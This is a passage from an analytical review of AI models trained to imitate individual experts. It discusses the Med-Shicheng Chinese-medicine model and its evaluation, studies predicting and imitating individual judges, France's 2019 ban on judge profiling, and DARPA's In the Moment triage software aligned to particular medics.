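value of a bad output = σ(β(z − r))

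loss = the average of (1 − value)

P_old is the probability the model assigned to the output before this stage, and P_new is the probability it assigns now. A positive r means training has made the output more likely. The function σ is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, β sets how quickly the value levels off, and z is the reference point.

If β is 1 and z is 0, every output has an r of 0 and a value of 0.5 before training. If training doubles the probability of a good output, r rises to 0.69 and the value to 0.67, which lowers the loss. Doubling the probability of a bad output reduces its value to 0.33 and raises the loss.

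The reference point z is there to make the model learn which output belongs to which case. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching outputs with the wrong cases and measuring how much more likely the model now makes them. If a model learned only to use Dr Zhao's favourite phrases for every patient, its r would rise, but so would z, and the loss would hardly change. However, they note that z quickly approaches zero if the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same good outputs. Med-Shicheng had been fine-tuned on the doctors' cases in stage four, so z may have done little to prevent this shortcut.

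KTO also works well on imbalanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples and gave more weight to the rest, KTO still matched or beat DPO. Luo's team cited both this tolerance and KTO's resistance to wrong labels as reasons for choosing it. KTO resists wrong labels because an output whose r is very far from z has almost no effect on training. For the same reason, it can ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. In a master's files, those might well include the rare cases in which the master departed from their usual practice.

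### What counted as a good output

KTO does not specify what makes an output good. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, used it to make reasoning models more factually accurate. In Med-Shicheng, an output was good if it resembled the doctor's record.

The team labelled the original records good. It then had models write further answers to the same cases, and a scoring model from an earlier stage compared each answer with the doctor's. Answers more than 90% similar in meaning were labelled good, and those less than 60% similar were labelled bad. The labels did not depend on whether the patient recovered. If a doctor prescribed badly, an answer that repeated the mistake would be labelled good, and a better prescription that differed greatly from the doctor's would be labelled bad.

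The similarity score also covers a long text, most of which is explanation and phrasing, as is the case with the token-by-token loss in supervised fine-tuning. An answer with one important herb replaced and the rest of the analysis unchanged could plausibly still score above 90%, even though a colleague would regard that herb as the main decision in the case.

Generating answers in this way turned 2,022 cases into 381,000 preference samples, or about 188 per case. The additional samples can teach the model different ways of expressing the same judgement, and which of its own answers to avoid, but they contain no new patients or new decisions by the doctors. If the samples were spread evenly across cases, Wang's 140 cases would account for more than 26,000 of them. Those samples would not fill any gap in the 140 cases, such as a condition that Wang seldom treated. The risk of overfitting therefore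 depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of samples.

### Disciples as raters

Luo and colleagues collected separate cases for evaluation and compared Med-Shicheng with seven other models. The five doctors' apprentices and students did the scoring, because three of the doctors had died and a full evaluation would have taken the other two most of a week. The paper reports 18 raters, all with senior titles, but its list by doctor has only 17: four each for Zhao and Wang, and three each for Qin, Du and Gu. Only six of these held a full senior title, and five held an intermediate one. The raters did not know which model had written which answer.

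Disciples are sensible evaluators in that they have watched the master work and can recognise habits that an outside doctor would miss. But they learned from the same teaching that went into the model's training data, and some may have helped to write it down. Their scores measure how well the model matches their idea of the master, which may be tidier than the master's actual practice.

Resemblance to the master counted for 50 of the 100 points, consistency with the theory of Chinese medicine for 20, and safety, completeness and fluency for 10 each. Raters scored each quality from 1 to 10, so an answer with the lowest mark for safety and top marks elsewhere would still receive 91 points. These weights are reasonable for testing imitation but would be hard to defend for deciding whether a clinic should use the model.

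Med-Shicheng had the highest average resemblance score for Qin, at 7.33 out of 10, and for Wang, at 6.9. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead for Gu, by 6.2 to 6.13, and further ahead for Zhao, by 6.6 to 6.1. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored only 4.45 for Zhao. Med-Shicheng's scores are impressive for such a small model, but DeepSeek-R1 achieved its scores without special training on these doctors.

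The differences also rest on very few ratings. The rating form covered five cases per doctor, so three raters would give each model 15 scores for Gu. Averages of 6.13 and 6.2 would then correspond to totals of 92 and 93, so one more point from one disciple on one case would have produced a tie. The form's estimated time for rating 40 long answers was 60 minutes, or 90 seconds to read each answer and give it five scores.

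At that speed, style probably affected the disciples' scores a lot. In interviews afterwards, they praised Med-Shicheng's writing style and length as well as its diagnostic thinking and choice of medicines, and complained that the general models were wordy. Med-Shicheng had learned to write like a Chinese medical case record, which made its answers recognisable even without its name. High marks for resemblance could therefore reflect how well it matched the masters' writing style as well as their decisions or reasons. Mixing the masters' own records in with the models' answers would have helped, since nobody knows what score a genuine record by Qin would have received.

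Tianyi, an earlier model, was trained on the same general texts on Chinese medicine as Med-Shicheng but had none of the later training on cases. It scored 5.05 for resemblance to Zhao, higher than GPT-5 and about one point lower than Med-Shicheng. Much of the resemblance therefore seems to come from the general texts, which included some articles on the five doctors. The remaining point could come from any of the later stages, two of which had little to do with Zhao.

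A model can match a doctor's decisions without reproducing the grounds for them. HuatuoGPT2-7B, an older medical model, gave the exact prescription and treatment principle in more than half of Du's test cases, but the other parts of its answers were rarely correct. Luo and colleagues suspect that its training data included those cases. Du's disciples still gave it the same average resemblance score as DeepSeek-R1. Du's books are widely available, so the large general models may also have been trained on some of his cases.

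### Disagreement between the disciples and the AI graders

Two language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also graded each answer against the doctor's record. An answer could earn up to 55 marks: 5 for completeness and 10 each for the analysis of causes, the syndrome, the treatment principle, the prescription and the use of the doctor's special theory. The table shows how many more marks DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 earned than Med-Shicheng. A negative number means Med-Shicheng did better.

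| Doctor | DeepSeek-R1's lead, graded by GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1's lead, graded by DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5's lead, graded by GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead, graded by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Gu | 6.8 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| Qin | 4.6 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Wang | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Zhao | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −3.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than Med-Shicheng for all five doctors, whichever model did the grading. GPT-5's grading seems somewhat biased towards its own answers. On Qin's cases, GPT-5 led DeepSeek-R1 by 5.7 marks when it graded itself, but by only 0.6 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the grading.

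The two AI graders disagreed most with the disciples over Qin. The disciples rated Med-Shicheng the closest to Qin of all eight models, while both graders placed it below all four large general models. Luo and colleagues treat the disciples' ratings as correct. They conclude that the AI graders relied on general knowledge of Chinese medicine and missed what was distinctive about each master, and that such evaluations therefore still need human physicians.

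This is a plausible explanation. A grader that knows the textbook will reward a good textbook answer, and only someone familiar with Qin will notice that Qin would have treated the patient differently. But the two groups may also have disagreed because they were doing different jobs. The AI graders checked each answer item by item against one record, while the disciples gave an overall impression based on years of knowing their master, and probably gave some credit for style. Neither group was tested on whether it could tell one master's work from another's, which would have been the most direct evidence. For now, AI grades are weak evidence that a model has captured an individual physician's judgement, and the disciples' ratings are better evidence but far from conclusive.

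The choice of grader also affects conclusions about how much material a practitioner model needs. The team argues that additional cases help more than additional writings, partly because Med-Shicheng did worst on Qin, who had few of either. That ranking comes from the AI graders, whereas the disciples' ratings put Qin among the model's successes. Either way, five doctors are too few to settle the question.

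### Dr Gu's influenza prescription

The final test used records from a clinical trial of one of Gu's prescriptions for children with influenza. Each model wrote a prescription from a patient's history, symptoms and physical signs. The team then measured how many herbs this prescription shared with the one in the trial. The team gave its AI graders a sample comparison in which two prescriptions of 12 herbs have five in common, an overlap of 42%.

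| Model | Average herb overlap |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.4 |
| Med-Shicheng | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-instruct | 21.6 |
| Tianyi | 17.2 |

Med-Shicheng did far better than the two weakest models in the table, one of which is a general-purpose version of the same small Qwen model, so the training clearly taught it something useful about prescribing. But it was less consistent from patient to patient than the large models, which the team attributes to its small size.

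The result is poor evidence that the model had captured Gu's prescribing in particular. Med-Shicheng was trained on 570 of her cases and her writings, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google without that training, came 7.5 points closer to her prescription. Most of Med-Shicheng's overlap with her prescription could therefore come from what doctors of this tradition commonly prescribe for a feverish child. To find out what the training on Gu added, the team would have needed to test the same model after stage three, before it was trained on individual doctors.

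A comparison by Xie and colleagues makes the general models' high scores less surprising. They gave 60 real outpatient cases to 16 language models and divided the same cases among 60 practising doctors of Chinese medicine. Five senior experts then scored the reports without knowing who had written them. DeepSeek-R1 outscored the doctors on 58 of the 60 cases. Three of the four models specialised in Chinese medicine did worse than the doctors. The fourth, which Xie's team adapted from OpenAI's GPT-4o, beat GPT-4o but not the strongest general models. The experts judged written reports, not results in patients, and the study also found invented details and questionable choices of herb and dose. Still, anyone building a practitioner model now has to show that it resembles its practitioner more than a capable general model already does.

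The trial was also an odd choice for studying individual judgement. Its published title names a single formula, Qingxuan Daozhi, so the target was presumably the same, or nearly the same, for every child. A program that ignored the patient and always printed that formula would have scored close to 100. The test measures whether a model can guess one standard prescription, but Gu's skill in ordinary practice lies in varying her prescriptions.

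Her ordinary cases give a slightly better result. For prescriptions, where nine of the ten marks depend on shared herbs, both AI graders scored Med-Shicheng about 0.4 marks higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Gu's cases, or roughly one extra shared herb in every two prescriptions. This may be a small sign that Med-Shicheng captured something individual to Gu, but both graders also scored GPT-5 higher than Med-Shicheng on the same item.

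### Whether the treatments work

Luo and colleagues start by observing that some doctors cure more of their patients than others, and that the best are scarce. But they did not use cure rates to train or evaluate the model. The five doctors were chosen for their distinction, and the model's value to patients depends on whether that distinction reflects better results.

The influenza trial could have supplied some evidence for one of Gu's prescriptions. It was randomised, ran at several hospitals, and measured children's symptoms and how soon their antigen tests turned negative. The Med-Shicheng paper cites the trial report without giving its results. Some herbal treatments for influenza have done well in careful trials. *Efficacy and safety of Qinxiang Qingjie oral solution* (Hu, Ma and colleagues) reports a double-blind trial of 231 children in which a different formula worked about as well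 as the antiviral drug oseltamivir. That result doesn't show that Gu's formula works, still less that the thousands of individual prescriptions in the five doctors' files do. Even if Gu's formula clearly succeeded, we would learn little about Med-Shicheng's version of it, because a prescription that contains 37% of the same herbs is a different treatment, which nobody has tested.

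## Predicting and imitating individual judges

Judges are obvious subjects for practitioner models because courts keep written records of what each judge decided and why, sometimes including hundreds of decisions by one judge on the same kind of question. Some researchers use these records to predict how a particular judge will rule. Others train language models to write as the judge would, though it is easier to show that a model matches the judge's style than that it matches the judge's reasons. Judges also differ from master physicians in that the law is supposed to be the same whoever applies it, which affects the whole project of modelling them individually.

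### Thirteen French judges

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The rulings come from 10,306 cases in the French courts of appeal, with one ruling per child. Zambrano chose custody because French law gives judges so much freedom in deciding it. The Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't say how to weigh them.

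A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in a form for each judgment, recording what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse, neglect or addiction, and practical matters such as housing, work and distance from school. Zambrano then trained three types of standard classifier to predict from the form whether the child would live with the mother, with the father or with both in turn: random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it; and support vector classifiers, which draw boundaries between groups of cases.

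Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the thirteen presiding judges who had more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. French words such as Orillon and Kochias replaced the judges' names.

The results are F1 scores. For a single outcome, such as "father", precision is the share of the model's "father" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual "father" rulings that the model found. F1 combines them:

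F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zambrano calculated F1 for each of the three outcomes and expressed the plain average as a percentage. The average matters because 67% of the rulings favour the mother, so a program that always predicted "mother" would be right that often. Its F1 would be about 80 for "mother" but zero for the other two outcomes, for an average of 27.

### The top score and the average

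The best model of a single judge scored 92.85 and the general model scored 82.63, but these figures come from different algorithms and different runs. The single-judge model was a support vector classifier trained on Orillon's rulings, and it got 60 of 63 test rulings right. In another run, with a slightly different balance of outcomes in the training data, it got 57 right and scored 86.54. The general model scored 88.59 on the same 63 rulings in that run, although its training data included no rulings by Orillon.

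It is fairer to test both models on the same judge's held-out cases and to count all 13 judges. Averaging Zambrano's figures for the second run this way gives the following F1 scores.

| Classifier | Each judge's own model | General model, same cases | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.9 | 78.8 | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector | 83.3 | 77.5 | 9 of 13 |

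The advantage is about three to six points, much smaller than it appears from the headline figures. It is still notable because the general model was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings as any judge's own model.

Zambrano also tested each judge's model on the other judges' cases. If judges merely applied the law to the facts, a model of one judge should predict a colleague's rulings equally well. With random forests, the average score fell from 84.6 on a judge's own cases to 78.5 on other judges' cases, about the same as the general model's. Zambrano concludes that judges follow individual patterns that do not transfer, and takes this to support legal realism, the view that a judge's personal outlook and habits help determine the ruling. Among the exceptions, the random forest trained on Faubers, a judge in Besançon, scored 92.14 on the cases of Kochias, who sat on the island of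 Réunion, while Kochias's own model scored 84.68.

### Other explanations for the drop

The judges worked in different places and years, so they probably saw different families. A model trained on Kochias's rulings learns about housing, work and lawyers in Réunion as well as about Kochias. Comparing judges from the same court would help to separate personal from local effects. Three of the judges sat at Caen for at least part of the period, and when each one's random forest predicted the others' rulings, the average score fell by only 2.7 points. For two judges at Lyon, it fell by more than six. With so few judges, we can't tell how much of the overall drop is personal rather than local.

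Random assignment of cases would solve this problem if courts really practised it. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) mentions difficulties in earlier studies that used this approach, including poor access to data and effects that may undermine the randomness. Zambrano also describes work in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta compared three judges who usually granted asylum with three who rarely did. The judges who rarely granted it heard a disproportionate share of vulnerable claimants, including minors. In such a court, a judge's record reflects the allocation of cases as well as the judge's own views.

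Siblings may have inflated the scores too. Zambrano set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, and the description of this split does not mention keeping siblings together. Siblings usually have nearly identical forms and often the same outcome. If one was in the training data and the other in the test, the judge's own model had in effect been trained on the answer. A model of another judge was not trained on the sibling's case, so its score would be lower even if all judges thought alike. The general model also did three to four points better on its own test set than on the 13 judges' cases, although it had no single judge to learn from. Siblings split between its training and test data would explain that advantage, but so would differences between courts.

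The facts on the form come from the finished judgment, which the judge wrote after reaching a decision. Some items, such as whether the father is a fit parent, are close to conclusions themselves. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings, but did not check the extracted facts this way. The wording of French judgments can also reveal the result. Zambrano notes that France's highest civil court traditionally introduces an argument with one formula when it will reject the appeal and another when it will allow it, which may be why an earlier team could predict its decisions with 98.6% accuracy. A form with fixed categories removes such clues, but it can't restore facts that the judge left out.

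The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most. Removing them lowered the F1 of Faubers's random forest from 0.81 to 0.51, while removing everything about abuse, neglect and addiction hardly changed it. French courts may not go beyond what the parties ask for, so if only one parent wants the child to live with them, almost any judge will rule the same way. Many of the correct predictions are therefore weak evidence of how the individual judge decides. The models weighted the remaining items differently. Practical matters accounted for 31% of the importance in Echevin's model and 9% in Kochias's. But as Dawes showed with formulas for clinicians, different weights can produce much the same decisions.

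A larger British study also found a modest effect. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, fine-tuned a language model on decisions from a set of 13,937 by the UK Employment Tribunal. Adding the judge's identity to the prompt raised the average F1 from 57.22 to 60.07. The best version, which scored 65.21, represented each judge by a learned list of numbers and adjusted how much that list counted for each possible outcome. It also learned from finer categories of outcome, so the judge's identity doesn't account for the whole gain. Sójka and colleagues warn that their facts, too, come from final judgments and may be presented in a way that supports the decision. On this evidence, knowing the judge probably improves prediction by a few points, and most of what a model can predict is common to all judges.

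### JudgeMeNot: writing as an Israeli judge

A model can predict an outcome without explaining it. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) aimed to reproduce the reasoning of individual judges in Hebrew, which has much less training text than English. Judgments are hard to use for supervised fine-tuning because the reasoning is scattered among procedure and facts and isn't written as answers to questions.

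The team generated the missing questions automatically. According to Papernotes' *JudgeMeNot*, a third-party summary of the paper, GPT-4.1-mini extracted the sentences in which a judge gave reasons, the system generated a question that each sentence would answer, and GPT-4o-mini checked the results. This produced 62,051 sentences paired with questions, without human labelling.

Razumenko and colleagues then trained a separate adapter for each judge on Gemma 3, a small Google model with 4 billion weights. Training had two steps, both using a memory-saving form of LoRA. In the first, the model was trained to predict the next word in the judge's complete opinions, which taught it vocabulary and phrasing. In the second, it was trained to answer the generated questions with the judge's own sentences. They compared the two-step method with Gemma with no training on the judge, with each step alone,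 and with Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, given retrieved passages in its prompt. The two-step method came closest to the judges' real sentences in wording, meaning and style. More text from a judge helped more than a larger adapter. Doubling the data raised BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, by 2.68 points, while doubling the adapter's rank raised it by 0.77.

The team also trained a classifier to tell a judge's real sentences from other text. Guessing would be right half the time.

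| Text to be told apart from the judge's own | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another judge's sentences | 84.3% |
| Gemma without training on the judge | 70.3% |
| Gemma after the first step only | 56.2% |
| Gemma after both steps | 49.8% |
| Gemma after the second step only | 49.6% |

Razumenko and colleagues conclude that their model's output is indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges, but the first two rows are a reason for some caution. The classifier separated two real judges more easily than it separated a judge from an untrained Gemma, which would be odd if it were responding only to personal style. Subject matter is a likely explanation, because Gemma answered questions drawn from the judge's own sentences and so covered the same points, whereas the other judge's sentences came from different cases. If so, part of the resemblance between the model's text and the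 judge's is due to the design of the test.

The questions also identify what is important in a case, and choosing that is a large part of judging. For example, a question about whether a witness's delay in coming forward affects her credibility already identifies the delay as important. The model learns isolated claims without the reasoning that connects them to a verdict, and the measures compare text without recording whether the model would decide as the judge did. At the level of single sentences, JudgeMeNot is good evidence that a model can imitate a judge's manner and some evidence that it can reproduce the judge's grounds.

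### Influences that opinions leave out

Even a perfect imitation of a judge's opinions might miss what influenced the judge's decisions. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) provides the best reason to worry about this. It repeats, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges.

The judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a senior officer, had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal issue was whether he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required this, which pointed to reversing the conviction, and half received a precedent that did not. The defendant also varied in ways that had no bearing on the legal issue. He was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence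 and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The judges tended to discount the precedent and favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Legal scholars call this formalism. Tests on many other models gave largely the same result. Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges, so it is unclear whether following the law more strictly made the model a better or worse judge.

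The influence of sympathy on the judges is an especially clear case of the gap between stated and actual reasons, and it raises a serious objection to training on published opinions. A judge cannot properly give a legally irrelevant factor as a ground for a ruling. If a judge is lenient towards remorseful defendants but always writes about precedent, a model trained on the opinions will learn to write about precedent and may not learn that remorse affects the rulings.

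Training on outcomes avoids part of this problem, because the lenient rulings remain in the record whatever the judge wrote about them. But the model would also need data on which defendants showed remorse. Published judgments usually lack the full factual record, as Posner and Saran note, and a judge who doesn't want to discuss sympathy has little reason to describe what prompted it. A classifier like Zambrano's could learn the pattern only if the form recorded the remorse.

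The experiment used one unusual case, and each judge saw only one version of it. It therefore shows that sympathy influenced the judges as a group, but not which of them it influenced or how consistently, which someone building a model of one judge would need to know.

Published reasons contain some useful information about individual judges. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had language models read past opinions by US Supreme Court justices and rate each justice on 14 questions of legal philosophy, such as natural law against legal positivism. The models then used the ratings, without the justice's name, to predict that justice's answer to the main legal question in a new case. Each test case appeared twice, once for a justice in the majority and once for a dissenter, so a model without the ratings would be right exactly half the time. With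 the ratings, average accuracy was 61.74%, and the best model reached 71.21%. Without them, the models sided with the majority 91% of the time, perhaps because they knew some of these famous cases from training. The ratings weakened this tendency, but the models still predicted only 41% of the dissenters' answers correctly.

### The French ban of 2019

In France, modelling a named judge can lead to prison. Article 33 of Law No. 2019-222, in force since March 2019, amended the code that governs the courts to forbid reusing the names of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of, in Zambrano's translation, "evaluating, analyzing, comparing, or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Because the rule covers effects as well as purposes, good intentions alone are not a defence.

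The law still allows people to study decisions without using the judges' identities. Zambrano therefore processed the names separately from the outcomes and linked the outcomes only to pseudonyms. However, the published tables give each judge's court and years of service, which might be enough for a local lawyer to recognise some of the judges.

The main argument for the ban is that profiles of judges can distort justice. When France's Constitutional Council upheld the rule in 2019, it accepted that profiling could put pressure on judges and lead parties to choose courts strategically. A judge who knows that a company publishes her rate of custody awards to fathers may start to adjust her decisions to control the figure. Profiles can also be wrong in ways that a judge can't easily rebut. A high rate may reflect the cases she receives rather than her own tendencies, and Zambrano's results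 show how hard it is to separate the two.

Opponents reply that judges exercise public power and that the public should be able to check whether they use it evenly. Under the English principle of open justice, judges' names and decisions are public by default. Sójka and colleagues rely on this principle. They consider it ethically troubling to profile a judge to gain an advantage in court, but they distinguish this from auditing a court to see whether similar cases get similar results. They kept judges' names out of their published results and restricted access to the data. The distinction between these purposes is sound, but the same model can serve both, and how it is used depends largely on who has it. Razumenko and colleagues withheld their trained models to prevent misuse.

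A ban also does not stop older forms of profiling. As Zheng and colleagues observe, lawyers often read a judge's past opinions before arguing a case. Experienced local lawyers also know the judges already. Their clients benefit from this knowledge, while a parent without a lawyer does not. Public statistics could reduce that inequality, though they would also make it easier to exploit differences between judges. Critics consider the French rule too broad because it covers comparison for auditing as well as commercial prediction. An exception for supervised research would address much of that criticism while keeping the protection against pressure.

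### Should a model preserve a judge's individuality?

Two families with the same circumstances should get the same custody arrangement, whichever judge they come before. If Judge Anatole would send the children to their mother and Judge Echevin would send them to their father, at least one family has lost something by chance. A faithful model of each judge would reproduce this difference indefinitely. The parties to a lawsuit also generally have to accept the judge they get, whereas a patient who dislikes a physician's approach can often find another. The case for preserving individual judgement is therefore weaker in court than in medicine.

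Much research on predicting judgments shares this view and treats variation between judges as a fault for technology to correct. Language models do seem to be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases, and found that the models' sentences varied significantly less. But consistent sentences can still be unjust, as they would be if a model gave every defendant twice the proper sentence.

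Defenders of individual judgement can point out that legislatures sometimes leave a question open on purpose. French custody law does not rank its factors, so two judges can weigh a child's wishes differently without either breaking a rule. The legislature wants someone to consider the particular child, and a rule taken from the average of all judges might do that badly. Merging judges' views by majority vote can also produce contradictory answers to connected questions. And disagreement between judges can show a higher court where the law needs settling.

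These are good reasons to let human judges differ, but weaker reasons to copy their differences into software. Judges are given this freedom so that they can respond to the case at hand, whereas a model applies tendencies from past cases. Some of those tendencies may be defensible views about children's welfare, and others may resemble the sympathy in the war crimes experiment, which no legislature intended to influence rulings. A training method that rewards only resemblance to the judge preserves both kinds.

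Equal treatment also doesn't rule out using a model of a single judge. If a model of Echevin decided every custody case in France, it would treat like cases alike and still judge as Echevin does. The objection would then be that nobody gave Echevin authority over all those families. A court would have to defend Echevin's way of weighing the factors on its merits, and the model's fidelity to Echevin would no longer be a reason to use it.

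Models of individual judges are easier to justify when they don't decide cases. Zambrano drew on a study of Chinese criminal sentencing by Wang and colleagues. They trained a "virtual judge" on each region's decisions, gave them all the same cases and measured how far their sentences diverged. Such an audit needs models that preserve the differences it is meant to find. A judge could also use a model of her own past rulings as a private check. If it predicted joint custody and she was about to refuse it, she could ask herself whether this case was really different from her earlier ones or whether she was just tired.

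## In the Moment: triage software set to match a particular medic

Military medics often disagree about whom to treat first. DARPA does not regard this as a fault to correct, unlike courts, which want two judges to treat the same family alike. In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment (ITM), a programme to match triage software to individual medics. ITM's software works from a handful of scores that summarise how the medic tends to choose, whereas Med-Shicheng learned from its doctors' full case records.

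### Decisions with no agreed answer

DARPA calls a decision difficult when trusted people disagree about it, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make choosing harder. To evaluate software on such decisions, DARPA borrowed a method from medical imaging, where radiologists sometimes disagree about the edge of an organ. Researchers collect many radiologists' outlines and check whether the software's outline falls within their range. If it does, they consider the software comparable to an expert, though its outline may not resemble any particular expert's. ITM applied this method to medics' decisions and added the aim of matching individuals.

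Matching the software to a medic is meant to increase trust. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to software. Turek, who managed the programme, contrasts this with the usual practice of basing trust on technical measures such as error rates. ITM's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to software that shares their own characteristics, such as tolerance for risk or respect for rules.

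*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's aim of developing software that can take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning that nobody checks each decision before it takes effect. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek also expected partly automated systems that a person could override. DARPA hired separate companies to measure how medics decide, to build the software and to evaluate it.

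### Turning a medic's answers into a profile

The process begins with a set of written scenarios. Each contains questions, called probes, that force a choice meant to reveal one tendency. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, give an example with two casualties and five possible courses of action. The medic's answers become scores on several decision-maker attributes. McVay and colleagues used four in their study of military medical personnel:

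- **Merit focus** is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prefers to look for more casualties rather than continue treating the ones they have.

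These four attributes are not a settled description of how medics differ. One early ITM study scored people on their willingness to deny or withdraw care, and later ones scored how much people valued the number of lives saved and survivors' quality of life. DARPA confirms that no standard list exists in *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025), its answers to companies seeking research funds. It wants attributes that apply across many situations and predict trust. But an attribute can predict trust without explaining much of how a medic decides. If two medics differ mainly in how soon they give up on a dying patient, the four scores could make them look identical.

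Even a well-chosen attribute is hard to reduce to one number. A medic who always favours her own unit when supplies are short, but never at other times, might get the same middling score as one who mildly favours it all the time. Cohn and colleagues therefore describe each attribute with a probability distribution, a smooth curve showing how often the medic's choices fall at each level. They estimated that an accurate curve needs 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but their experiments used far fewer. One study used about 12 per attribute and the next used six per scenario, and a smooth curve drawn through so few answers can look much more precise than it is.

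They also assume that the underlying attribute stays constant while behaviour changes. Someone who cares most about saving many lives might start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical once enough are safe. This assumption is sensible, but it makes the description harder to test, because treating either kind of patient can reflect the same attribute. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance when they expect each choice.

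To compare the software with the medic, Cohn and colleagues gave it the same kind of probes and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. With P for the medic's distribution, Q for the software's and M for their average, this is:

JSD = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all, so a low divergence means high alignment. If a medic favours her own unit in 80% of probes and the software does so in 40%, the average is 60% and the divergence is about 0.12.

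This measure compares overall tendencies and can miss disagreements about individual patients. If the medic favours her own unit in five cases out of ten and the software does so in the other five, the divergence is 0, even though they disagree on every case. A good alignment score is therefore weaker evidence that the software matches the medic's decisions than a count of how often the two choose the same patient.

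### Ways of steering the software

The simplest method is to describe the medic's attributes in the prompt. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues tested this by writing 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (an earlier version of merit focus). Each prompt defined an attribute and told the model to show a high or low level of it. Cognitive scientists had labelled the possible answers, and the team counted how often the model picked one whose label matched the prompt.

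Because language models have biases and their answers vary from one run to the next, Hu's team then improved on the prompt by sampling several answers. To get a high-fairness decision, they ran the high-fairness prompt five times and the low-fairness prompt five times. An option gained a vote each time the first prompt produced it and lost a vote each time the second did. Suppose the high-fairness prompt produces option A three times and option B twice, while the low-fairness prompt produces A four times and B once. A ends with 3 − 4 = −1 and B with 2 − 1 = 1, so the system chooses B. A simple majority under the first prompt would have chosen A, which the model seems to favour regardless of its instructions.

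With Meta's Llama 2 13B, accuracy for low levels of the attributes rose from 50.6% without steering to 76.1% with the prompt and 86.4% with the prompt and votes together. The same treatment lowered Falcon 7B's accuracy for high levels from 60.6% to 46.5%. Both models are old and small, but prompting alone still left many errors in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which reached 74.1% in *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025). In both studies, accuracy means agreement with the label that a scenario's author gave each answer. It measures how well a model follows an instruction to be fair or cautious, which is easier than predicting what a real medic would do.

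*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method in which a formula, rather than the language model, makes the final choice. The model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, guided by five similar solved scenarios in the prompt, and the formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's profile. The model needs to score the options only once for the formula to choose for any number of people, and anyone can inspect the scores behind a choice. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, but their company, Kitware, also built it into its triage software for ITM.

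Case-based reasoning needs no language model. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues developed this approach for ITM in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, and Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) set out its steps in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*. The program stores past decisions, each with an analysis of its likely effects and the attribute level it expresses. When a new case arrives, the program lists the possible decisions and finds the stored decisions most similar to each. If the stored decisions most like "treat the first patient" express merit focus of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the program estimates 0.8 for that option, or a little more or less if some are closer matches than others. It then chooses the option whose estimate is nearest to the medic's score.

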